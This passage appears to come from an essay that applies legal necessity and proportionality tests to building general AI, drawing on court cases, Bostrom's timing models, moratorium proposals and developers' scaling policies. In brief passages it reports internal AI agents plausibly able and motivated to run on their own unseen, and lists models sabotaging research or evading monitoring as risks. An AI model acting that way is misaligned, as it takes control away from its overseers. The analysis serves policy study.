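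This is a sensible way to match each decision to what the person making it knows, but it does not settle who adds up the deaths from a hundred reasonable operations. Under their scheme, that job seems to belong to national leaders, under the same body of law that Lubell and Cohen find too weak to do it. Lubell now leads a research project on the problem at five institutions. The University of Oxford's *Cumulative Civilian Harm in War* says the project aims to demonstrate the "blind spot" in the law and design a framework to restrict cumulative harm. The project's partners at Georgetown, according to the Georgetown Center on National Security's *What We Do*, are studying how decision-makers weigh cumulative harm now, when no formal rule requires them to.

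### Oil Platforms

The International Court of Justice has been more willing to consider a whole operation when judging self-defense between states. In *Oil Platforms* (ICJ 2003), the court examined two American attacks on Iranian oil installations during the Iran–Iraq war. In October 1987, after a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, an American-flagged ship in Kuwaiti waters, US forces attacked the Reshadat platforms. In April 1988, a mine damaged an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, and injured ten sailors. Four days later, US forces attacked two more groups of platforms, Salman and Nasr, as part of a larger operation, Praying Mantis, that also destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft.

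Iran's case concerned only the platforms, but the judges held that they could not assess the proportionality of the 1988 attacks in isolation or ignore "the scale of the whole operation". They found Praying Mantis as a whole disproportionate as a response to one mine, laid by an unidentified party, that had killed nobody. They also found the part that destroyed the platforms disproportionate, so the choice of unit did not decide the outcome. They thought that the 1987 attack, which stood alone, might have been proportionate if it had been necessary.

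If a court judged each part of a response separately, a state could weigh the same mine against the platforms, then against the first frigate, then against the second. The state would be using one injury to justify three reprisals, just as the ten raids all relied on the same benefit.

The judges assessed the necessity of the attacks on the platforms separately from the rest of the operation. They noted that the United States had complained repeatedly to Iran about mines and attacks on ships but never about military activity on the platforms, and that its forces had hit one of them as a "target of opportunity". Separate assessment makes sense here, because an unnecessary attack remains unnecessary whatever the rest of the operation achieves. The ICJ also considered the American claim that Iran had carried out a series of attacks in the months before the first American strike. It found that,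 even taken together, they did not amount to an armed attack on the United States grave enough to justify self-defense. The judges therefore rejected the American defense, but Iran lost its own claim on a separate point about the treaty protecting commerce between the two countries.

### A shooting beside a highway

Courts outside the law of war have also had to decide how much of an event to judge. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered a police shooting from 2016. Roberto Felix, an officer outside Houston, had stopped Ashtian Barnes because of unpaid tolls linked to his rental car. Felix told him to get out, but Barnes started the engine. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. Two seconds later he fired into the car, killing Barnes.

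The lower courts applied the "moment of threat" rule, under which they considered only whether the officer, Felix, was in danger when he fired. He was clinging to a moving car, so they ruled for him without considering whether he should have jumped onto it.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. Under the Constitution, police force must be reasonable in all the circumstances, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a court cannot judge those circumstances with "chronological blinders" on. Earlier events may show why a driver's ambiguous movement looked threatening, or why it should have looked harmless. She added that the final moment will often matter most, because the court is reviewing the officer's choice in that moment.

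The unit therefore remained the decision to shoot, but judges now have to consider more of the relevant evidence. The Court declined to decide the harder question for necessity, which is whether an officer's part in creating the danger can make a shooting unreasonable. Once Felix was on the doorsill, he may have had no safer option than shooting, but a few seconds earlier he could have stayed on the road.

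An earlier case suggests one way to deal with both decisions. In *County of Los Angeles v. Mendez* (2017), deputies entered a couple's shack without a warrant, saw the man holding what turned out to be a BB gun, and shot them both. The Supreme Court held that a shooting is not unreasonable merely because an earlier, separate violation led to it, but it left the couple free to seek damages for injuries caused by the unlawful entry. The deputies could therefore be responsible for the entry even if the shooting was reasonable. Similarly, the government that skipped negotiation could be responsible for that decision even if it now has to fight on.

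### Roads, bogs and a railway

In environmental law, the main worry is that someone will choose a small unit on purpose. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. They must compare the action with alternatives, though they need not choose the least harmful. If an agency could divide a project into pieces too small to have significant effects, it would never have to write the statement.

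In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service had assessed a logging road in an Idaho forest separately from the timber sales it was meant to serve. A federal appeals court required a single assessment, because the road was justified only by the timber, which could not be hauled out without it. The court also noted that the agency had counted the timber among the road's benefits but left out the environmental effects of cutting it. Once the road was built, the court reasoned, the agency would be strongly inclined to approve the sales, since it could recover most of the cost only by selling timber.

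Small projects can escape review even when nobody has split up a larger one. In 1999, the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, which required environmental assessments for peat extraction only above a certain size. Many smaller sites were together destroying bogs, and no peat project in the country had ever been assessed. The court held that a state may not set its thresholds without considering the cumulative effect of projects.

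The US Supreme Court chose a narrower unit in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, approved it after writing more than 3,600 pages on the railway's effects and comparing several routes. An appeals court found the review inadequate because the Board had not fully examined the extra oil drilling the line would encourage, or the refining of that oil on the Gulf Coast.

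The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that an agency must study the effects of the project before it, even if they appear later or far away, such as polluted runoff that kills fish downstream. The agency need not study separate projects that the railway might encourage, especially ones it does not regulate. Kavanaugh argued that endless review had delayed construction and raised its cost, and that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable decision about where to stop. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board could not lawfully have refused the railway over what others did with the oil, so it did not need to study those effects.

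The ruling concerned separate projects, so it does not allow an agency to split up its own project. But deference gives agencies more room to decide which projects count as separate. The Board had weighed the railway's economic benefits against its environmental harm, and most of the traffic would be oil. Counting the benefits of carrying oil but not the harm of producing it looks uncomfortably like what the Forest Service did with the timber.

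### Evasion, workability and control

Environmental law forbids developers to split a project into parts, while the law of war forbids bombing separate targets as if they were one. These rules are consistent because people can evade different kinds of test in opposite ways. They can pass a test with a fixed threshold, such as a significant effect on the environment, by dividing the activity into units small enough to fall below it. If the test instead weighs harm against benefit, they can pass by choosing a larger unit, so that the value of one target offsets the damage around a worthless one.

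A small unit is usually more workable. A platoon leader cannot estimate a war's total casualties before each shot, and Kavanaugh thought that agencies could not trace every consequence of a railway without delaying it for years. This is a weaker reason to choose a small unit when the decision-maker already has information about the whole. Generals and ministers review the progress of a war anyway, so considering its cumulative harm would add much less work.

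What each agency controlled explains more of these decisions. The Forest Service could have refused both the road and the timber sales, so the judges made it assess them together. The Board could refuse the railway on some grounds but could not regulate the wells. Both results fit the rule of testing the largest course of action an agent can decide on. That rule also supports Lubell and Cohen's view that the high command should answer for a war's total harm.

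The rule works less well when nobody controls the whole program. The Board reviews the railway, other regulators review the wells and refineries, and each can reasonably take the others' decisions as given. The Board compared routes through Utah with each other and with not building the line. Comparing the railway, wells and refineries as a group against leaving the oil in the ground would require authority over all of them, which perhaps only Congress has.

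## Building general AI judged as one undertaking

Congress may be able to make a single decision about a railway and the oil wells it serves. Nobody has similar authority over general AI, but people still argue about whether anyone should build it, much as they argue about whether a country should have gone to war.

Applying the necessity test to the whole undertaking requires knowing its goal, the harm it risks, who would suffer that harm, and the alternatives. Supporters mainly hope that general AI will cure diseases, extend life and speed up science. Critics fear that it could escape human control and, at worst, kill everyone. Almost none of the people in danger are liable. A farmer in Peru who has never used a chatbot, for example, has done nothing to lose her right not to be killed, so the risk to her could be justified only as a lesser evil that prevents much greater harm. The main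 alternatives are never building general AI, building it later, and building specialized systems instead.

### Launching now, later or never

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a detailed case for building general AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers it together with *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse aging. Bostrom thinks building it is more like risky surgery for a heart patient who will otherwise soon die than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make.

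His simplest model assumes that people will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately, with a probability x of failure, increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x can be as high as 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent.

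This is closer to a proportionality test than a necessity test, because the only alternative is never launching. It also counts only people alive today and leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct stance.

The model gives a year that AI takes from someone the same weight as a year it gives. A lesser-evil justification requires more than that. In McMahan's rescue case, soldiers may kill a bystander only if doing so saves at least five people. A failed launch costs each person 40 years and a successful one gains each person 1,360. If the lost years count five times as much, launching passes only if

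5 × 40x ≤ 1,360(1 − x).

The limit falls from 97 percent to 87 percent, a small change because the assumed gain is so large. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls from 33 percent to 9 percent.

One could object that bystanders get extra weight because they gain nothing, whereas everyone stands to gain from a successful launch. The surgery analogy supports this objection, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent. People also differ in how much they would gain. Bostrom says that the old, sick and poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable should, so an early launch would endanger some people partly for the sake of others. Some people who would gain from an early launch on Bostrom's assumptions do not want one. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for accelerating AI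 abhorrent in present circumstances.

### A five-year moratorium

Bostrom also compares launching now with launching later, which is a real necessity comparison. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. In most versions of his model, the best delay is at most a few years. Longer waits make sense only if the risk is very high and falling at a moderate rate. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls, waiting achieves little.

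The weight we give to harm can change the result. Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and a five-year moratorium would reduce that to 10 percent. On Bostrom's assumptions about mortality, about 12 percent of people would die of other causes during the moratorium. The table shows the average years per person, compared with never launching.

| Option | Years lost to AI | Years gained | Years lost, counted five times |
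|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch after five years | 3.5 | 1,080.2 | 17.6 |
| Launch now | 8.0 | 1,088.0 | 40.0 |

Launching now loses 4.5 more years per person to AI than launching after a moratorium and gains 7.8 more, so it passes if all years count equally. If the years lost to AI count five times as much, the added loss is equivalent to 22.4 years, and launching now fails. Even with that weighting, both launches easily pass when compared with never launching, so that comparison alone would not show that the moratorium might be better.

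Bostrom advises moving quickly until general AI is possible, then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system.

He says much less about extending life without superintelligence. He accepts that effective anti-aging treatments, whether from specialized AI or ordinary medicine, could justify a long delay. He writes that if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch. But he does not estimate how likely such treatments are, saying only that they are more plausible if general AI is decades away.

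The answer could depend on that estimate. If people could expect to live L years without superintelligence, the acceptable risk of extinction in his simplest model would be 1 − L/1,400. Treatments that raised L to 100 would lower the limit only to 93 percent. Raising L to 700 would lower it to 50 percent, and at 1,400, longer life would not justify any risk of extinction.

### Tools instead of general AI

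Opponents of building superintelligence say more about alternatives. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The institute later reported almost 65,000 signatories, including eight Nobel laureates and political figures as different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

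The statement compares building superintelligence now with building it later. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, adds that AI tools could help solve the world's most pressing problems. But neither condition for lifting the ban tests necessity, because scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe and the public could want it even if tools would do just as well. Requiring public support does address consent, which is missing from the surgery analogy, although a majority cannot consent for everyone else.

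Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, compares general AI with a less dangerous alternative. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised in 2025), he argues that we should close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose, and that developers should build powerful, trustworthy tools instead. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he writes that people must keep AI a human tool to get "all of the benefits without the risks". He has since argued on the institute's podcast for purpose-built tools, with legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

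If tools could provide all the benefits, general AI would fail even the ordinary version of the necessity test, because its extra risk would serve no purpose. If they could provide only some, we would have to ask whether the rest justify the extra risk. Tools have risks too. Bostrom warns that specialized AI could help more people make biological weapons or enable swarms of autonomous drones.

Aguirre's description also suggests options between narrow tools and the systems he opposes. For example, a general system that could answer questions on any subject but not act on its own might provide many of the benefits at less risk.

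Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a harder line in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bostrom reports that they want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Yet they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of people genetically engineered to be extremely intelligent. They are therefore comparing building it soon with building it much later.

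The leading developers' best-known statements of purpose don't compare general AI with specialized systems. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that general AI benefits all of humanity, which assumes that someone will build it. DeepMind's founders spoke of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, which describes the benefits of building general AI and so compares it at most with doing nothing. Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the forefront.

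Anthropic's argument compares general AI built by Anthropic with general AI built by less careful companies. It may justify Anthropic's own participation if the others would go ahead regardless, just as a similar argument may justify a state in occupying an island before its rival does. It is weaker if Anthropic's progress makes the others go faster. It cannot help to justify the whole undertaking, because if nobody built general AI, there would be no careless builders to compete with.

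### Where the undertaking ends

Anyone applying a necessity test to a war can usually assume some end, such as the enemy's surrender. Developers have not agreed on what would count as finishing general AI. OpenAI's charter defines general AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Bostrom declines to define either general AI or superintelligence, because his argument doesn't depend on their exact boundaries. He also notes that superintelligence may come through a series of advances and deployments, with no particular moment of launch.

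Where development stops matters for a necessity test. Suppose developers could stop at AI that does most intellectual work about as well as people, inflicting 10 units of harm and averting 40, or continue to superintelligence, inflicting 60 and averting 80. Continuing passes when compared with doing nothing, but it inflicts 50 more units of harm than stopping and averts only 40 more. Someone who judges "AI development" as a single program ending in superintelligence will miss the better option of stopping earlier.

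The solution is to treat each stopping point as a separate program and compare the programs. People already disagree about where to stop. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow developers to build general AI below the level of superintelligence, while Aguirre would prohibit both.

### Who could decide not to build it

Bostrom observes that "Nobody has full control over AGI [artificial general intelligence] timelines". The companies don't meet the conditions for joint action either, because they are competing to build similar systems and none sees its work as its share of a common plan. If one company stops, the others continue, and that outcome may be very different from a world without general AI.

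However, different agents have some of the options. Bostrom describes three kinds of pause. A company that is ahead can use its lead to take extra precautions, though he thinks any lead is now only a few months. A government can impose a moratorium in its own country. Several governments can agree on a ban, the only one of the three that could stop general AI everywhere.

He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to less cooperative countries or into secret military programs. Computing hardware might keep improving, which would make progress dangerously fast when the pause ended. Governments might need such strong enforcement powers that the world became more authoritarian. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

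The necessity test should include these possibilities because it compares building general AI with a pause that people could actually carry out. But the earlier rule about an agent's own failings also applies. A government may count the chance that another country would cheat, but it may not reject a treaty because it would itself cheat. Similarly, a company may not call a pause unworkable because it plans to lobby against it.

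### Dividing the undertaking by aim

The way a goal is described can also determine whether general AI counts as necessary. "Find a drug for lung scarring" leaves open which kind of AI to use, or whether to use AI at all. "Cure all diseases within a decade" may leave no alternative to general AI. "Build a machine that can do any intellectual work" certainly leaves no alternative, but it describes the means rather than a benefit.

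Bazargan judges a war separately by each of its aims, and a similar approach could avoid this. We can list the specific benefits that people expect from general AI and ask whether each one requires a general system. Two results from late 2026 suggest that the answer varies by benefit.

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and half of untreated patients die within about two to three years. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had treated the first patient in a Phase III trial of rentosertib, a drug it had found with AI. Phase III is the last stage before approval.

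*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes a drug candidate found with two AI platforms specialized for drug discovery. The first, PandaOmics, analyzed data from patients' tissue, networks of interacting genes and the scientific literature, and ranked genes whose proteins a drug might block. It ranked TNIK highest, an enzyme that researchers had not studied as a target for this disease. The second, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket in the enzyme, and the researchers made and tested the most promising ones. They had a candidate ready for preclinical development about 18 months after they began looking for a target.

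PandaOmics has some connection to work on general AI because its components include generative pretrained transformers, the kind of network that underlies general language models. But a company can use such a network for one task without building a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work.

Rentosertib may still fail. The early trials mainly tested safety, first in 78 healthy volunteers and then, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, in 71 patients in China who took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. They tolerated it, but only larger trials can establish how much it helps. Rentosertib therefore shows that specialized AI can produce a serious candidate drug for a deadly disease, but not that specialized AI could cure most diseases, or do so as quickly as general AI might.

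The other result, in pure mathematics, concerns the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about bounded linear operators, a well-behaved class of rules for transforming the points of a space. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every such rule maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar is always true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting that matters most for mathematical physics. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a proof that it is not, giving an operator that maps no closed subspace into itself except zero and the whole space.

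Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that an internal Claude research model found the proof on November 14, nine days after reading a construction from OpenAI's work on a related problem. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) found that the formal version passed three separate proof checkers and that its statement matched the original problem.

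Neither account says whether the model was general-purpose, but it probably was. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes an internal research model that worked on another mathematical project as general-purpose. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) also reports that general-purpose models reasoning in ordinary language solved substantially more mathematical problems than models specialized in formal proof.

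That is evidence that a general system was useful for this aim, but it does not show that one was necessary. A specialized system with the same investment might have caught up, and human mathematicians might have solved the problem eventually. The mathematical result is still stronger evidence of the need for a general system than the lung fibrosis result, but it does less to justify exposing people to danger. Lung fibrosis kills people, whereas waiting a few more years for the counterexample would have done no obvious harm.

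The model that found the counterexample also exists already. Its success may count in favor of having built it, but someone who wants to build a more capable model needs to name a benefit that existing models cannot provide.

### Combining the aims

Judging each aim separately can be unfair to general AI, because one system can serve many aims and its developers take on the risk only once, when they build it. A similar problem arose with the army that could free hostages and destroy missiles in the same invasion. Suppose a general system causes 25 units of harm, no matter how many aims it serves.

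| Aim | Specialized systems | Harm averted by general AI | Extra harm inflicted by general AI | Extra harm averted | Verdict on general AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curing disease | [2, 30] | 45 | 23 | 15 | Fails |
| Cleaner energy | [1, 10] | 15 | 24 | 5 | Fails |
| Basic science | [1, 2] | 12 | 24 | 10 | Fails |
| All three | [4, 42] | 72 | 21 | 30 | Passes |

The three aims together justify the general system, though none does alone. Listing them separately is still useful because we must then credit the specialized systems with what they could achieve. If the general system inflicted 40 units of harm, it would easily pass when compared with doing nothing, since it would avert 72. But it would fail when compared with the specialized systems, because it would inflict 36 more units of harm than they would to avert 30 more.

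Some benefits of AI should not count toward the decision to develop it. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could counter new biological weapons, but he also expects that AI systems approaching that level could make such weapons easier to produce. Protection from weapons that people could make only with AI's help is a program-dependent benefit, so it cannot count, but protection from weapons that people would have made anyway does. Once dangerous AI exists, a government deciding what to do next may count both, because it can no longer prevent the danger by not starting development.

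### Whether to use this unit

The best argument for judging the undertaking as a whole is that doing so includes the option of not building general AI. A developer planning its next model will usually compare it with a slightly smaller or safer version, or with a few months' delay. It would have no reason to compare the model with a large effort to develop specialized medicine, because that is an alternative to the whole undertaking. Alternatives can also disappear along the way, as in the war whose first stage ended any chance of negotiation. Researchers and money that could have gone into specialized tools go into general systems, and people come to depend on those systems. Someone judging the whole undertaking can consider the alternatives before that happens, although an undertaking judged necessary may still contain unnecessary parts.

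The best argument against judging the undertaking as a whole is that nobody faces it as one decision. Bostrom says his models treat the timing of superintelligence as if someone could set it by turning a knob. Even if the whole undertaking is unnecessary, a company's chief executive still doesn't know whether to stop, because the answer depends on what competitors would do. Much of the undertaking is also in the past. Companies have already built general-purpose models, so it is too late to choose to build only specialized ones.

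This objection is strong when the agent is a single company, but much weaker when it is a group of governments. Keep The Future Human points out that governments have already set limits on nuclear technologies, space weapons and human bioengineering. If people who can decide together should be tested together, governments that could negotiate a ban have to compare building general AI with not building it, including the chance that the ban would fail.

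Governments may also be able to agree on less than a ban. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, the two sides might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centers were idle. Each government would only have to decide whether a joint pause was better than continuing its own training runs, not whether the world should ever have general AI.

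## Training runs, scale-ups and deployments judged one by one

Each company decides what to train next, how much computing power to use and who gets access to the result, though none can decide by itself whether the world builds general AI. An act-level test of a company's decisions takes its existing models as given, and usually its rivals' plans as well.

| Decision | Main new danger | Less risky alternatives |
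|---|---|---|
| Training run | The model gains a dangerous ability, or thieves copy it | Train a more specialized model, or improve security first |
| Scale-up | Abilities grow faster than the company can test for them | Train a smaller model, or study the current one for longer |
| Internal use | The model sabotages research or evades monitoring | Limit what it can reach, or have people approve its actions |
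| Public release | Users cause harm with the model's help | Delay, restrict some abilities, or admit only vetted users |

Internal use belongs on the list of acts to judge because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has heard of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on their own without people's knowledge, at least on a small scale.

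Developers sometimes choose the less risky version of a step. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a broad release of its model Astra but initially limited access to the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Astra had reached the level of cyber ability that OpenAI calls "critical". Restricted access probably preserves much of the benefit, since the testers can use those abilities to find and fix weaknesses, and it keeps a powerful tool from criminals. To justify a full release, the benefits of giving everyone else those abilities would have had to outweigh a lot of extra danger. But this comparison starts with a finished Astra, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI needed to train the model.

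### An invented example in four steps

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer wants to lower the chance of a catastrophic pandemic. It could build a general AI system in four steps: two training runs, a period of internal use and a public release. Each step carries a 0.5 percent risk that the AI causes a catastrophe. The finished system would lower the risk of a pandemic by 3 percentage points, but an unfinished one wouldn't lower it at all. At any time, the developer could instead build a specialized system for designing vaccines, which would lower the risk of a pandemic by 2 points and carry a total risk of catastrophe of 0.2 percent.

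Four steps that each carry a 0.5 percent risk add up to a total risk of almost exactly 2 percent. The table applies the one-for-one rule before each step, counting only the remaining risk.

| Review before | Risk of finishing the general system | Extra risk, compared with the specialized system | Extra pandemic risk removed | Verdict on the general system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step one | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1 | Fails |
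| Step two | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1 | Fails |
| Step three | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 | Passes |
| Step four | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | Passes |

In the three-stage war, fighting on became necessary because the enemy stopped negotiating. Here the alternative stays open throughout, and the verdict changes only because the developer has already taken part of the risk. The last two verdicts are correct for someone who takes over after step two. But a developer that completes all four steps has imposed 1.8 more points of risk than it had to, to remove 1 more point.

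The timing of the first review therefore matters a great deal. If the developer treats the two training runs as research and waits until just before internal use to hold its first serious review, it will honestly conclude that it should finish the general system.

Each review also has to count all the steps that remain. If a reviewer compared only the next step's 0.5 points with the finished system's 3, step one would pass, because it would seem to add 0.3 points of risk to remove 1. This is the mistake of weighing one raid's harm against a whole campaign's benefit. The opposite mistake is to credit a step only with what it delivers by itself, in which case every step before the release would fail, even in an excellent program.

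The one-for-one rule favors the developer, because it treats a death the AI causes as no worse than a death from a pandemic. If risks the developer imposes count five times as much, as in McMahan's rescue case, finishing the general system fails even before step four. Compared with the specialized system, the last step then adds the equivalent of 1.5 points of risk and removes only 1. The specialized system still passes when compared with doing nothing, since it adds the equivalent of 1 point and removes 2.

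### What current rules test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set out what each company will do as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but in May 2026 the company said it was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Developers also have to consider SB 53, a 2025 California law, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which they can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

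| Text | Unit | Question | Can rivals' risks reduce what it requires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | All public models and the riskiest internal ones, every three to six months | Do the benefits justify the risks? | Yes, with extra approval and disclosure |
| OpenAI's framework | Each model that reaches a set level of ability | Do safeguards reduce the risk enough? | Yes, under conditions |
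| Google DeepMind's framework | Each model that reaches a set level of ability | Do safeguards reduce the risk enough? | Possibly, if others do not adopt similar measures |
| EU Code of Practice | Each model, throughout its life | Are its risks acceptable? | The test concerns the model's own risks |
| SB 53 | Each new model at release, and internal use | Does the developer have a published plan, and does it follow it? | The law leaves the level of acceptable risk to the developer |

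None of these texts requires a developer to show that a safer alternative would be inadequate. Under OpenAI's framework, models with "high" abilities need safeguards before release, and models with "critical" abilities also need them during development. Google DeepMind's framework works similarly, and a September 2025 update extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments. Companies that sign the EU Code agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable under criteria they set themselves.

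A limit on acceptable risk can't replace a necessity test. In the four-step example, a limit of 1 percent per step would permit the whole general program, even though the specialized system would be better. A model can be well within every risk limit and still be unnecessary if a smaller one would have served the same purpose.

Anthropic's policy weighs risks against benefits, which makes it closer to a proportionality test. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits of its current models justify their risks. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has in use on a given date, rather than one model or the whole undertaking, though the company may analyze similar models together. Between reports, Anthropic must also analyze any model that is significantly more capable than those already covered.

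Anthropic used to apply a fixed limit to each step. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

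Of the five texts, the new policy comes closest to stating a necessity condition, in an appendix. If a competitor adopts a precaution that significantly reduces an important risk, and Anthropic could adopt it at comparable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match the result. This is the ordinary idea of necessity, but the clause applies only to precautions that some competitor has already adopted, so it would never lead Anthropic to consider a specialized system that nobody has built. It also does not necessarily require delay.

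The appendix requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for having contained the risk of catastrophe. The appendix doesn't require delay when a competitor is close behind and may be careless, which unfortunately seems to be the most likely situation. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in cases beyond the two where delay is required.

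### Counting only the added risk

A developer whose rivals have already released dangerous models can argue that its own model makes little difference. OpenAI's framework allows for this argument. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", a line that drew criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may do so only if overall risk does not increase. OpenAI also said it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

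The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose three companies offer models that are equally useful to terrorists and together lead to 6 units of harm. Strict safeguards at all three would prevent the harm, but each company that adopted them would turn away legitimate users and lose 1 unit of benefit. If only one company adopts them, terrorists use another company's model and the harm is still 6 units.

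| Companies with loose safeguards | Harm inflicted | Harm averted by serving legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 6 | 3 |
| Two | 6 | 2 |
| One | 6 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

As long as at least one rival has loose safeguards, each company can truthfully say that its own loose safeguards add no harm and provide a benefit. Together, the three inflict 6 units of harm to avert 3. The harm is overdetermined, like the damage to the pumping station. Requiring OpenAI to stay stricter than the least careful company slows the decline in safeguards, but it still lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards as that company loosens its own, and another company could then cite OpenAI's change to justify doing the same.

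Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. Its policy therefore lists what the company plans to do regardless of others in one column, and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. The second column is stricter, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. That is a reasonable description of a single company's position. As with the two army units outside the town, the better arrangement requires the parties to act together.

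The policy also limits how Anthropic may use its rivals' conduct to justify its own decisions. The company must still report when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If the argument about added risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

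The policy's definition of this argument concerns the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems, and the word "unavoidably" matters. Some of those risks may exist partly because Anthropic is competing. If a rival hurries its next model because Anthropic has just released one, Anthropic is partly responsible for the danger from that model. Like a state whose preparations prompt a rival to send its fleet, the company should count only the risk that its rivals would have imposed anyway.

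Google DeepMind's framework raises a similar question, because the February 2025 version said that the company might adopt some protocols only if other developers did too. SB 53 is stricter in one narrow respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get from a source other than an AI model of this general kind, so a developer cannot rely on the fact that a rival's chatbot would reveal the same information.

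### A threshold for overall progress

One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers more than individual models. The company worries that AI will speed up AI research so much that all the other dangers arrive sooner. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate. The doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for much of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

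On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos 5.2, with a document saying that the company did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, to say that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

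Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other about where Anthropic's research is heading. Reviewing models one at a time may therefore reveal little about a program, since each model might be only a modest improvement on the last while the interval between models keeps shrinking.

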